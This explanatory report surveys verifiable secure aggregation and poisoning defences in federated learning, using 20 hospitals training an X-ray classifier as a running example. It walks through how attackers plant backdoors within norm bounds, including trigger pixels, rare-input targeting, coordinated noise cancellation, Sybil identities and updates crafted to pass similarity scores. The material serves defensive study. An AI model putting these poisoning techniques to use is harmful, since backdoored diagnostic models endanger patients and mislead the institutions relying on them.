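In Armadillo, each client encrypts its update with its own short key instead of using masks between pairs of clients. The sum of the encrypted updates can be decrypted with the sum of the keys. Each client splits its key into shares for a committee of other clients. The committee members add up the shares they hold, and the server uses the results to reconstruct the total key, which decrypts only the total update. Here too, the client must prove more than the size of its update. It must also show that it encrypted the update correctly, that the random error built into the encryption is small, and that the shares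 belong to the key it used.

In *EIFFeL*, a 2022 design by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, the clients take the place of Prio's servers. Each client splits its update into shares for all the others, who verify it with Prio's method. This supports almost any rule, including ones much more complex than a norm bound. But Ma and colleagues say each client's work grows in proportion to n²ℓ, where n is the number of clients and ℓ is the length of the update, and they rule EIFFeL out for mobile phones for that reason. Since n² drops from a million with 1,000 clients to 400 with 20 hospitals, EIFFeL is worth reconsidering for small groups of well-equipped institutions.

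### Catching a cheat and finishing the round

If a client's range proof fails in RoFL, the server knows which client is at fault and discards its update. But a wrong mask shows up only in the total, so the server can tell that somebody cheated but not who. It then abandons the round and tries again with other clients. ACORN's simpler version, ACORN-detect, has the same limitation. So does *OPA*, in which Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024) reduced each client's part in a round to a single message.

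Abandoning a round protects the model, but it lets any participant halt training. A company with a million phones can select another group and will probably avoid the attacker. The 20 hospitals have no one else to select, so one hostile hospital could block every round without being identified. A protocol is called robust if it can remove the cheating participant and finish the round.

ACORN-robust, the stronger version of ACORN, uses a dispute procedure to identify malicious clients. Ma and colleagues estimate that it would usually need 9 to 13 rounds of communication for groups of 500 to 2,000 clients, depending on how many are malicious.

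Armadillo always needs three rounds. A client can cause difficulty by sending a correct share of its key to one committee member and a false share to another. If the first member includes the client in its total and the second leaves it out, the totals are inconsistent and the server cannot reconstruct anything. The members therefore have to agree on whom to exclude, even though some may falsely accuse innocent clients. A member who receives a bad share reveals it to the server, with a proof that it decrypted the share correctly. The server checks the share against the client's commitment, rejects false accusations, and tells the whole committee which clients to drop. If a few members send false totals, error correction repairs the result.

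| Design | Who checks the contribution | Does the round finish if a client cheats? | Rounds of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | The other clients | Probably (see below) | 4 |
| RoFL | One server | Not if the masks are wrong | 6 |
| ACORN-detect | One server | No | 7 |
| ACORN-robust | One server, with help from clients | Yes | 9 to 13 in most runs |
| Armadillo | One server and a committee of clients | Yes | 3 |

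The round counts come from Ma and colleagues, who contradict themselves about EIFFeL. They treat it as robust in their comparison and in their choice of baseline, but in their review of related work they list it among the protocols that may have to abort.

The number of rounds matters when the clients are phones, because the server waits for a fixed time in each round and drops whoever is late. More rounds mean more dropouts, so the server has to wait longer each time. In a simulation with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds in total and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341. The comparison is uncertain because nobody had implemented ACORN-robust, so the researchers estimated how much computation it needs. Most of the difference is also waiting time, which would shrink if the clients were hospital servers with reliable connections.

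Armadillo has a more basic problem for the hospitals, which is that its committee must have more members than the encryption key has entries. The key has 256 entries, and the tests used 512 members, so a project with 20 participants is far too small. Armadillo, like most recent single-server designs, is meant for large populations of devices.

Robustness also makes Armadillo depend more on the server. Its privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may snoop and collude with some clients. A server that broke the rules could forward an honest client's encrypted share with the wrong commitment, and the committee member's complaint would then reveal the share. The papers on RoFL and ACORN-detect claim privacy even against a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues point out that neither includes a formal proof. They also argue that the usual proof technique fails once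 clients have to prove things about their inputs, because it changes a random value after the client's commitment has already fixed it. The hospitals therefore shouldn't treat the privacy claim as settled, although this doesn't show that the older protocols are insecure or that a secure one is impossible.

### What the proofs cost

Proofs take much longer than the secure aggregation they protect. The table compares the published measurements, with server times given per client.

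| Design | Entries in the update | Client time | Server time | Upload | Client hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, length | 262,000 | 157 s | 19–20 s | 75 MB | Cloud machine, 16 virtual processors |
| RoFL, length | 262,000 | 514 s | – | 75 MB | Cloud machine, 2 virtual processors |
| RoFL, largest entry | 262,000 | 154 s | 19–20 s | 51 MB | Cloud machine, 16 virtual processors |
| ACORN | 250,000 | Under 80 s | – | – | – |
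| Armadillo | About 1,000 | 1.1 s | 0.003 s | 166 KB | Apple M4, one thread |
| Armadillo | About 16,000 | 15 s | 0.015 s | 660 KB | Apple M4, one thread |

The 2025 figures are for much smaller updates than RoFL's 2023 figures, which makes them look much better. A comparison at about 8,000 entries is fairer. At that size, RoFL's client took 5.5 seconds to prove a bound on the largest entry, and the proofs in Armadillo add up to about 7.5 seconds. Armadillo proves more and used a single thread of a laptop chip, so clients have gained something, but probably not much. The improvement is clearer at the server. RoFL needed 0.57 seconds to verify one client's proof, while Armadillo needs at most about 0.015 seconds per client because it checks all clients' proofs in one batch. If a batch fails, the server has to check the proofs one by one to find the bad ones, so an attacker can remove this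 saving for a round by submitting a bad proof.

The time and traffic grow in proportion to the size of the model. If the hospitals' X-ray classifier had eight million weights, RoFL would take each hospital about 80 minutes per round on the larger machine and require an upload of 2.3 gigabytes. The server would spend more than three hours checking 20 proofs, although it could divide the work among several machines. Over 100 rounds of training this is a serious burden, but institutions could bear it for a model they train once a year. Ma and colleagues say that their system is for small models and that large language models are out of scope.

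Lycklama and colleagues found several ways to reduce the overhead, each with a drawback. One is to compress the update before proving anything about it. On a network with 273,000 weights, this cut the total training time from an estimated 100 hours to about nine, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. Secure aggregation without any proofs took less than an hour.

Another approach is to check only some of the entries. The server picks entries at random after the clients have committed to their updates, so a cheating client cannot know which ones to keep small. This reduced the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds. It works only when the rule limits the largest entry, because under a limit on the update's length, a single unchecked entry could make the whole sum wrap around. The researchers assumed that an attacker must break the bound in at least 0.5% of the entries. Under that assumption, checking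 about 3,700 of 262,000 entries misses an attack about once in 100 million tries. But an attacker who needs to change only one entry would escape almost 99% of the time.

Lycklama and colleagues think that such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. That is plausible for a deep network, where behaviour depends on many weights together, but it isn't true of logistic regression, where the white-corner backdoor from the earlier experiment depended on one weight. However, logistic regression models are small enough for the server to check every entry.

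The choice of proof system involves a similar trade-off. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, which are quick to produce but slower to verify. For about 8,000 entries, Groth16, an alternative, produced a 192-byte proof that the server could verify in a hundredth of a second. However, the client needed ten minutes to create it. Groth16 also requires a trusted setup, in which someone generates the public parameters and must then destroy the secret values behind them. Anyone who kept those values could forge proofs.

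The most recent work extends proofs from the clients to the server. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) has the server prove that it applied the agreed filter to the updates and averaged the rest correctly. Generating and verifying the proofs took minutes at the scale tested. But the server sees every update in the clear, so the design does not solve the hospitals' problem as it stands.

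### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the numbers the server adds up obey the public rule, but not where they came from. Hospital 7 could have obtained (3, −2, 1) by training on real scans or mislabelled ones, or by picking three numbers that suit its purpose. The 100 poisoned digits in the baseline experiment would pass any check on format, and even a proof that the hospital had run the agreed training algorithm would not expose false labels. The bound limits how far one contribution can move the model, which defeats attacks that depend on oversized updates.

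That limit applies to each contribution, so an attacker with several identities can exceed it. If hospital 7 could register under four names, it could submit (3, −2, 1) four times. Each copy would pass, but together they would add (12, −8, 4) to the sum, a vector with a length of about 15, or three times the bound. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. RoFL and Armadillo both assume a public key infrastructure, a system that ties each participant to a cryptographic key, but this prevents the attack only if the procedure for issuing keys stops a participant from getting several.

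Lesaignoux and colleagues outline two ways to authenticate contributions. In the simpler one, each client signs its commitments with a registered key. Anyone can then check that a contribution came from an eligible participant, but they can also see who took part in which round.

The other uses group signatures. A manager issues a signing key to every member, and a signature proves that some member of the group made it without showing which one. Ordinary group signatures would let a member submit many times unnoticed, so the researchers suggest a linkable kind. With these, anyone can tell when two signatures from the same round come from the same member, but signatures from different rounds can't be connected. A common way to do this is to attach a tag that the signer computes from its secret key and the round number. If hospital 7 submits twice in round 12, the two tags match and the server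 can reject the duplicate. In round 13 the hospital's tag is different, so nobody can link it to the round 12 submissions.

The signature also has to cover the session and the round number. Otherwise, an attacker could resubmit a signed contribution from an earlier round. In the scheme of Lesaignoux and colleagues, the signatures also help keep the server from quietly omitting a hospital or inventing one. Every signed contribution goes on a public, append-only board before a deadline, and the server's proof must account for all of them.

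Linkable signatures only stop a participant from using one key twice. An attacker who persuades the manager to issue four keys can still submit four contributions, and the signatures will look unrelated. Lesaignoux and colleagues leave deciding who should receive a key to existing solutions. This is hard for phones, because an attacker may be able to create thousands of accounts easily, but it is mostly paperwork for 20 hospitals, since each is a known institution that can sign a contract and register a key in person.

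The hospitals would probably do better with ordinary signatures. They all know who is taking part, so anonymity gains them little, and it would prevent them from excluding a hospital in round 13 for a failed proof in round 12. A permanent record of who submitted what would also help them trace a poisoned contribution later. But a signature identifies the hospital's key, not the person using it. An intruder who controls hospital 7's computers can sign as hospital 7, and four colluding hospitals can each produce valid signatures with their own keys.

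## Setting the norm bound, and the poisoning that stays within it

A proof system enforces whatever norm bound the hospitals set, even a useless one. The hospitals therefore need to know how much influence an attacker can have within a given bound, and which kinds of poisoning can succeed with that much influence.

### How far one update can move the model

Suppose that 40 clients send updates in each round, that an honest update has a length of about 2, and that the server averages the updates. If one client multiplies its update by 100, the update's length becomes 200 and it moves the average by 200/40 = 5. The 39 honest updates can move the average by at most 39 × 2/40 = 1.95, and only if they all point in the same direction. Usually they partly cancel, so the attacker controls how the model changes.

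*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker can use this to replace the whole model. The attacker trains a backdoored version of the shared model and submits the difference between the two, scaled up to offset the averaging. Late in training, honest updates are small, so the next shared model is almost exactly the attacker's version.

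A norm bound of 3 removes most of this power, because the same client can then move the average by only 3/40 = 0.075. An attacker can regain some of it by controlling more clients or by sending poisoned updates over many rounds.

| Attacker | Largest possible move of the average |
|---|---|
| One client in 40, no bound, update scaled 100 times | 5 in one round |
| One client in 40, bound of 3 | 0.075 in one round |
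| Ten colluding clients in 40, bound of 3 | 0.75 in one round |
| One client in 40, bound of 3, 500 rounds | 37.5 in total |
| One hospital in 20, bound of 3, 100 rounds | 15 in total |

The totals for many rounds assume that the attacker always pushes the model in the same direction and that nothing counteracts this, but honest clients' updates often do. If the attacker teaches the model to misread a kind of image that honest clients also hold, those clients' next updates will correct the mistake. The bound is therefore much more effective against attacks that honest clients' updates can correct.

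The calculation also assumes that every update has equal weight. Many federated systems weight each update by the number of records behind it, and the server usually accepts the number the client reports. If 39 clients report 100 records each and an attacker claims 10,000, the attacker's update gets 72% of the weight. Even with a length of 3, it can move the average by about 2.2. The hospitals should use equal weights or cap the number of records that a participant can claim.

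### Choosing the bound

A good bound lies just above the length of an honest update. Sun and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with one attacker among the 30 clients in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it.

Lycklama and colleagues found the same pattern on digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs:

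| Task | Too tight | Effective | Too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Photographs | 1 | 5 | 30 |

Tightening the norm bound limits how far an attacker can enlarge its update, but it also makes honest clients shrink theirs, so the model learns more slowly. With a bound of 0.1, for example, a client whose update has a length of 2 must scale it down to one twentieth of that length.

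The hospitals can't simply copy a bound from another project, because the length of honest updates depends on the model, the training settings and the data, and it changes during training. If honest updates shrink from length 2 to 0.5 as the model improves, an attacker who always sends updates of length 3 goes from having 1.5 times an honest client's influence to having 6 times.

Lycklama and colleagues therefore recalculate the bound during training. The clients report the lengths of their updates, and the server sets the bound at 1.5 times the median, because half of all updates would exceed the median itself. The bound varied between 0.24 and 0.86 on the digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 on the photographs. This bound stopped attacks on common inputs without slowing the training.

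The median also prevents a few clients from raising the bound much by lying about their lengths. Suppose 17 honest hospitals report lengths between 1.6 and 2.4, and three dishonest ones report 1,000. The mean would be over 150. The median is the average of the tenth and eleventh smallest reports, which are both honest, so the bound can't exceed 1.5 × 2.4 = 3.6. The server doesn't need proof that the reports are true as long as fewer than half of the clients lie. However, the server learns the length of each update, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy. They point to protocols that can approximate the median without revealing the lengths.

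The rule can reduce the influence of honest updates from hospitals with unusual patients, because those updates may be longer than the rest. If the bound is 3 and a children's hospital produces an update of length 4, the hospital has to shrink every entry by a quarter. Before settling on a multiplier, the hospitals should check which of them regularly lose influence this way.

### What the bound stopped

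Lycklama and colleagues (2023) ran simulations to find out which attacks still work under a well-chosen bound. In the digit task, 3,383 clients each held one person's handwriting, and 30 took part in each round. In the photograph task, 100 clients held uneven shares of the CIFAR-10 images, and 40 took part in each round. At the start, the digit model was already 88% accurate and the photograph model 80%.

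The attackers wanted the model to misclassify one kind of image and get everything else right. The researchers call this a backdoor even when the images contain no trigger. Some attacks targeted common inputs, and the attackers wanted the model to label ordinary sevens as ones or green cars as birds. Others targeted tail inputs, which are rare in honest participants' data. These were European-style sevens, with a bar through the stem, and Southwest Airlines planes that the attackers wanted the model to label as trucks.

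Without a bound, one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update by a factor of 30 for the digits or 100 for the photographs. Bounding the norm stopped every single-round attack, on both common and tail inputs. The researchers tried three advanced attacks designed to work within a known bound, so the defence did not depend on keeping the bound secret.

An attacker who controlled one client in every round did no better on common inputs. Without a bound, this attacker kept the success rate above 95% on the digits and 80% on the photographs. With the median-based bound, the rate stayed below 10% throughout training. The bound failed only when the attacker controlled many of the clients in each round:

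| Task | Corrupt clients per round | Attack success rate on common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Up to 2 of 30 (6.7%) | Close to zero |
| Digits | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | Above 50% |
| Photographs | Up to 2 of 40 (5%) | Low |
| Photographs | 20 of 40 (50%) | Above 50% |

At the higher levels, attackers who trained normally on mislabelled data achieved at least 60% of the success rate of those who could send any update they liked. The bound therefore removes much of the advantage of model poisoning over data poisoning, but it does little about data poisoning itself. The three colluding hospitals described earlier would be 15% of the participants, which is more than the bound comfortably withstood on the digits but less than the level at which it clearly failed.

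### Tail inputs and triggers

Persistent attacks on tail inputs succeeded despite the bound. A single client that took part in every round reached a 50% success rate after about 75 rounds on the barred sevens and about 500 on the Southwest planes. A client that only trained on mislabelled images was again at least half as successful as one that manipulated its updates.

The difference comes from the honest clients' later updates. When the researchers let an attacker plant a backdoor in a single round without the bound, those updates almost completely removed a backdoor on common inputs within a few rounds. A backdoor on barred sevens lasted for at least 200 rounds, because few honest clients had any barred sevens to correct it with. The researchers also tested images of pure random noise, which no honest client would hold. Even with the bound, the model learned the attacker's labels for these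 images almost perfectly in under 100 rounds.

An attacker can turn common inputs into tail inputs by adding a trigger, such as a particular mark in the corner of an ordinary seven, because only the attacker has images with that mark. Adding a small pattern of pixels to the common images raised the success rate by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on the photographs.

Suppose the hospitals train a logistic regression model on their X-rays, and a white corner pixel needs a weight of 6 to turn "urgent" into "routine". As in the baseline experiment, the honest hospitals' updates never lower that weight. Under a bound of 3, hospital 7 can raise it by 3/20 = 0.15 per round, so the attack takes 40 rounds, and each of hospital 7's updates would pass the length check.

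Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proved a related result for neural networks. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a small, deliberate change causes a model to misclassify. Suppose that changes of size ε are enough to fool the model on each of k target inputs. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, an attacker can get the same wrong answers on the unchanged inputs by altering the weights of one layer by no more than

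ε · √k / ρ,

without affecting the answers on honest data. Here ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to the different inputs are. Most neural networks are vulnerable to small adversarial changes, so the weight change can be small as well. The researchers also derived a lower limit on the change, which rises as the target inputs become more similar to the honest ones. This fits the experiments, in which unusual inputs were easier to attack than common ones.

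However, the theorem's main condition is that the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, honest and poisoned together, which is rarely true when a project has a large dataset. The theorem explains why a small change can be enough, but it doesn't show that one always is.

### How often the attacker takes part

Researchers disagree about how well norm bounds work. Sun and colleagues concluded that the bounds considerably limit known backdoor attacks. Wang and colleagues replied with a paper subtitled *Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that simple bounds protect real federated systems as well as much more elaborate defences do. Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' different assumptions.

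| Researchers | Attacker's aim | Attacker's presence | Do honest clients hold the target inputs? | Verdict on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Misread sevens by chosen writers | Every round or every tenth round | Yes | Effective |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Lower overall accuracy | Up to about 1% of clients | Not relevant | Effective |
| Wang and colleagues | Misclassify rare inputs | Every tenth round, or 0.5–5% of clients | No, in the main tests | Ineffective |
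| Lycklama and colleagues | Misclassify common or rare inputs | One round or every round | Common ones yes, rare ones hardly ever | Effective except against persistent attacks on rare inputs |

Earlier attacks often assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of clients, but Shejwalkar and colleagues consider far smaller shares realistic. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. With a simple defence and 1% of clients corrupt, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most of the researchers' tests.

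They also call plain averaging "highly robust", which is harder to accept, because accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when just one client in 10,000 sent manipulated updates. More importantly, these tests used untargeted attacks, so they don't contradict the finding that backdoors on rare inputs can get past a bound.

Wang and colleagues used a norm bound of 2 for their digit and photograph tasks. An attacker who took part in one round in ten could still plant the backdoor by data poisoning alone. Less frequent participation only slowed the attack. But the success rate dropped when the researchers gave honest clients some of the rare images with correct labels. The attack remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of these images, and weakened further when they held 90%.

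This partly reconciles the results, because Sun and colleagues deliberately gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the targets. They also found that attacks became less successful when fewer than 1% of clients were corrupt, and warned that an attacker with many rounds available might find a better strategy.

When a company has millions of users, an attacker's main difficulty is getting phones selected for training. Sun and colleagues describe realistic systems as having ten million phones or more, with 100 to 1,000 selected per round. If a server picks 100 of ten million phones, each phone has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked. An attacker would need about 10,000 phones to appear in every tenth round on average. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that persistent attacks are unlikely in such systems and that norm bounds are well worth having.

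The 20 hospitals do not benefit from this because all of them take part in every round, so one dishonest hospital is always 5% of the participants. A training run of 100 rounds is also longer than the 75 rounds that the attack on barred sevens needed, and each hospital has slightly more weight among 20 participants than a client had among 30.

Shejwalkar and colleagues considered small groups of institutions, such as hospitals, and found data poisoning completely ineffective there, even against plain averaging. But the data poisoning they tested was again untargeted, whereas the single poisoned owner in Chaudhari's baseline experiment planted a backdoor that worked every time. Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained software. Contracts deter institutions from cheating, but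 they don't keep out an intruder or a dishonest employee.

### Why rare honest data makes the problem hard

Lycklama and colleagues argue that any rule that stops attacks on tail inputs will also make the model worse at learning from rare honest data.

They start from theoretical work by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Large datasets usually contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Each rare kind may appear only a handful of times, but together they make up a substantial share of the data. A model can't learn a general pattern from two or three examples, so on this view it has to memorise individual cases from the tail to learn accurately.

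Suppose only hospital 7 treats a rare lung disease that needs urgent care. If the hospital labels its scans correctly, the shared model should learn from them, even though no other hospital can confirm the labels. But the model will learn just as readily if the hospital labels the same scans "routine". The two updates may differ only slightly in their numbers, and both can be within the bound. A rule that stops one hospital from teaching the model something the others have never seen will block the correct labels as well as the false ones.

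Wang and colleagues saw this happen with Krum, a rule that accepts only the update closest to the others. They gave pictures of Southwest planes to an attacker and, with correct labels, to ten honest clients. Krum never accepted an update from any of the 11. In another test, one honest client had 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline. Krum rejected this client's updates too, and the model was poor at recognising those planes. Krum compares individual updates, so hospitals that hide theirs can't use it, but a version that worked on hidden updates would also reject honest clients like these.

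Reducing the model's capacity to memorise has a similar drawback. When Wang and colleagues used narrower networks, the backdoor was harder to plant, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell.

The argument is convincing for natural tail inputs that only one participant holds, but weaker elsewhere. If three hospitals treat the rare disease, two honest ones can counteract a malicious third. The organiser could look for such overlaps when choosing participants, or supply correctly labelled examples of important rare conditions itself. The argument is also weaker for triggers, because no honest hospital needs the model to learn that a white mark in the corner means "routine". Cropping the corners of every scan would remove that trigger without affecting any diagnosis, but the defender doesn't know which trigger to look for.

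### Adding noise to bounded updates

Adding noise is another way to limit memorisation. The hospitals may want differential privacy anyway to protect patients. In federated learning, the server can apply it to whole participants by limiting the length of every update and adding noise to the sum. The noise obscures small changes to the weights, including those an attacker makes within the bound.

Adding a little noise helps somewhat. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a bound of 5 alone did not stop the backdoor, but adding a small amount of noise weakened the attack without much harm to accuracy. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) had mixed results in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. On photographs, a bound alone reduced the attack success rate from 90% to 26%. In classifying tweets as positive or negative, a bound left the rate at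 about 43%, and noise lowered it to 35%. In predicting the next word in Reddit comments, the bound left success rates of 60% to 70% on three targets, and noise lowered the rates for two of them by only about five points. This amount of noise was also too small to give participants reasonable privacy.

Persistence also helps the attacker here, because a steady push adds up faster than random noise. If nothing counteracts it, a push of 0.075 per round adds up to 37.5 over 500 rounds. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 along the same direction partly cancels out from round to round, so it typically adds up to only 0.025 × √500, or about 0.6. Stopping a persistent attacker therefore takes much more noise, which damages the model.

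*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) found that the tight bounds and heavy noise needed to defeat its attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. Wang and colleagues could also suppress their backdoor with noise, but accuracy fell, and more so for the rare planes than for ordinary images, as the memorisation argument predicts.

If the hospitals don't trust the server, each can add noise to its own update before sending it. This noise conflicts with the norm bound, because small amounts of noise in many entries make an update very long. With 262,000 entries and a standard deviation of 0.025, the noise alone has a length of about 0.025 × √262,000, or 12.8. The hospitals would have to raise a bound of 3 to at least 13 to let honest updates through, and an attacker who left out the noise could use the whole 13 for poison. To prevent this, each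 hospital would have to prove that it shortened its update before adding noise and that it drew the noise honestly, which is much harder than proving the update's length.

In *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues studied attackers who evade local noise. In their main tests, each client added noise during its own training to protect individual records. Thirty of the 120 clients took part in each round, and six of those 30 were malicious. The server ran one of six defences that inspect individual updates and filter out suspicious ones.

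The researchers found that noise weakens a backdoor but also hides it. Malicious clients that applied the noise honestly planted a weaker backdoor than those that skipped it, but their updates looked much like everyone else's and the filters often missed them. Several of the filters could spot the clients that skipped the noise. The researchers then designed an attack called RING, in which malicious clients coordinate their noise so that each update looks normal but the noise cancels when the server adds the updates. Across four datasets, RING had an average success rate of 90.3% against the six defences, compared with 57.5% for attackers who applied the noise honestly and 51.9% for those who skipped it.

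The 20 hospitals could not use those filters anyway, because secure aggregation hides the individual updates. For them, the more relevant results are the ones without a filter. The table gives the attack success rates on handwritten digits:

| Malicious clients among 30 | Noise applied honestly | Noise skipped | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 89% | 87% |
| 4 | 82% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 97% | 99.95% | 99.98% |

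If there is no filter to evade, an attacker gains nothing from RING and can leave out the noise. Li and colleagues did not test a proven limit on the length of each update, which would weaken both strategies. Still, their results show that noise is an unreliable defence against poisoning when the attacker is responsible for adding it.

Noise that the server adds to the total affects every update, so no participant can avoid it. When Li and colleagues added enough of it in the digit task to cut RING's success rate from 99.9% to 42%, the model's accuracy also fell from 88% to 11%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. They attribute this partly to honest updates receiving noise twice, once from the client and once from the server. Hospitals with several servers could avoid the double noise by adding it only centrally, as PRECAD does, but the noise would still affect rare honest data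 more than common data.

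## Testing hidden contributions for harmful behaviour

Norm bounds and noise apply in the same way to every update, regardless of its effect on the model. A more direct defence is to test each contribution and exclude the harmful ones. When updates are visible, the organiser can add a hospital's update to the shared model and check the resulting model's answers on some test scans. When updates are hidden, either the servers run the test inside MPC, or each hospital runs it and proves that it did so correctly. Either way, the test needs a reference to compare the contribution with, and the choice of reference largely determines what the test can detect.

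### Scoring updates on other hospitals' scans

A validation set is a collection of records with known answers that an organiser uses to measure a model's accuracy. The 20 hospitals may have no public validation set that resembles their patients. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each participant's update on the other participants' private data.

Each client splits its update into shares for a few servers, along with a random sample of its own records. For every client, the servers randomly pick a committee of clients whose records will test the update. If up to t clients may be dishonest, the committee has 2t + 1 members, so most of them are honest. Member j's records give client i's update the score

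sᵢⱼ = A(wᵢ, Dⱼ) − A(w, Dⱼ),

where A is the share of the records Dⱼ that a model classifies correctly, w is the current shared model and wᵢ is the same model after client i's update. A positive score means that the update helped.

For each client, the servers sort the 2t + 1 scores, drop the t/2 highest and t/2 lowest, and average the rest. They then rank the clients by this average and leave out the bottom t. They also reject any update that is much longer than the median. The servers do all of this on shares and reveal only the combined update, so nobody learns a score or whose update they left out.

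Suppose the hospitals allow for two dishonest participants, so each committee has five members. An honest hospital's update gets scores of +1, +1, +2 and +2 percentage points from honest members and −100 from a dishonest one. The servers drop −100 and one +2, and the remaining scores average about +1.3. But if both dishonest hospitals are on the committee, the scores might be +1, +1, +2, −100 and −100. Trimming removes only one of the false scores, so the average falls to about −33 and the servers exclude the honest update.

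This would matter for a small group. With 20 hospitals, both dishonest ones are on a given committee about 5% of the time, so they could get roughly one honest hospital excluded per round. The servers exclude exactly two updates, so each honest exclusion also lets a dishonest update through. Using the median of the five scores would prevent this. The problem would rarely occur in the published tests with ten dishonest clients among 100, because a committee of 21 has about two dishonest members on average and the servers trim five scores from each end.

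In those tests, Choi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the defence and could freely choose the scores that dishonest committee members gave. The table shows the model's accuracy after 500 rounds.

| Data | Norm bound based on the median | Distance from a trusted update | Cosine similarity | SLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 88.3% | 96.5% | 86.3% | 97.4% |
| Clothing | 70.9% | 79.8% | 71.4% | 83.0% |
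| House numbers | 19.8% | 30.8% | 43.1% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 21.8% | 29.1% | 22.1% | 73.3% |

SLVR was clearly better on the harder tasks, and its accuracy on photographs was still 72% after 1,000 rounds with 20 dishonest clients. The results also show that a norm bound can fail against untargeted attacks once 10% of clients are dishonest, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues had considered shares of up to about 1%. But every attack in the comparison tried to lower overall accuracy, which is what SLVR measures, and none planted a backdoor.

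### Why a clean validation set misses a backdoor

Accuracy is an average over the validation records, so it doesn't change if none of those records activates the backdoor. In the logistic regression example, the model multiplies the corner pixel's weight by zero for every scan with a black corner, so hospital 7 can raise that weight by any amount without changing the update's score. Adding more validation scans from honest hospitals doesn't help, because those scans have black corners too.

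Hospital 7 can also train its backdoored update on its real scans, which would give the update a good score. The accuracy filter that SafeNet applies to its owners' models has the same weakness.

The servers could add possible triggers to the validation scans, but they would have to guess the right one. A small 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 possible positions for a one-pixel trigger and about 15.6 billion for a trigger made of any four pixels.

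Attacks on tail inputs are detectable in principle, because honest hospitals may hold a few of the affected scans. But in SLVR's running-time tests, each client supplied only ten validation records. If one scan in 1,000 shows the rare condition, a committee of five clients has a 5% chance of holding even one example. If one member has any, the score it reports will probably be the lowest, and the servers will trim it. They have to discard isolated low scores because a dishonest member could have invented them.

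### Comparing updates with a trusted direction

Instead of measuring accuracy, the servers can compare each update with one they trust. In a rule called FLTrust, the organiser trains the current model on a small trusted dataset, such as public scans, to produce a reference update g\*. Client i's update gᵢ then gets the trust score

Tᵢ = max(0, g\* · gᵢ / (‖g\*‖ ‖gᵢ‖)).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The organiser rescales every update to the length of the reference and weights it by its trust score, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a very long update.

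Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, apply this rule to hidden updates. Each client calculates its own trust score, encrypts the score and the weighted update, and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the formula. One server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted values. A second server, which supplies the trusted data and holds the decryption key, decrypts only the totals and divides the total weighted update by the total score. If the two servers collude, they can read every client's weighted update.

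The clients need the reference update to calculate their scores, so an attacker knows it before choosing what to send. Suppose the reference is (3, 4, 0), where the third entry is the weight of the corner pixel. Hospital 7 sends (3, 4, 2). The cosine is 25 / (5 × √29), or 0.93, so the update keeps 93% of its weight while raising the corner pixel's weight. If the other 19 hospitals send the reference update, the corner weight rises by about 0.09 per round and would reach the value of 6 from the earlier X-ray example in about 70 rounds.

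An honest children's hospital might score much lower. If its scans mainly affect a part of the model that the trusted data hardly affects, it might send (0, 1, 5), which gives a cosine of only 0.16.

Fan and colleagues argue that a client sending an arbitrary update will get a very low weight. That is true of an update chosen at random, but not of one built around the reference. They tested no poisoning attacks and instead rely on FLTrust's record of withstanding more than 90% malicious clients.

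Their speed figures also need independent confirmation. They report that a client can produce a Groth16 proof in about one second for a model with 9,000 weights. Lycklama and colleagues needed ten minutes to produce a Groth16 proof for 8,000 entries, and it checked only a simple bound. Different hardware is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Looking for the majority among the updates

FLAME, a defence by Nguyen and colleagues, doesn't need any trusted data. It assumes that more than half of the clients are honest and that their updates point in similar directions. The server calculates the distance between every pair of clients,

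dᵢⱼ = 1 − (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖),

where Wᵢ is client i's model. A clustering algorithm then looks for a dense group that contains more than half of the clients, and the server discards everyone outside it. Next, the server shortens the remaining updates to the median length, averages them and adds noise in proportion to that median. The last two steps are meant to weaken any backdoor that the clustering missed.

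In Nguyen and colleagues' procedure, the server sees every update. Yordanov's bachelor's thesis, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (2025), moved the whole procedure into MPC with active security. Its private version reveals only the new model, while its "leaky" version also reveals the length of each update and all the pairwise distances.

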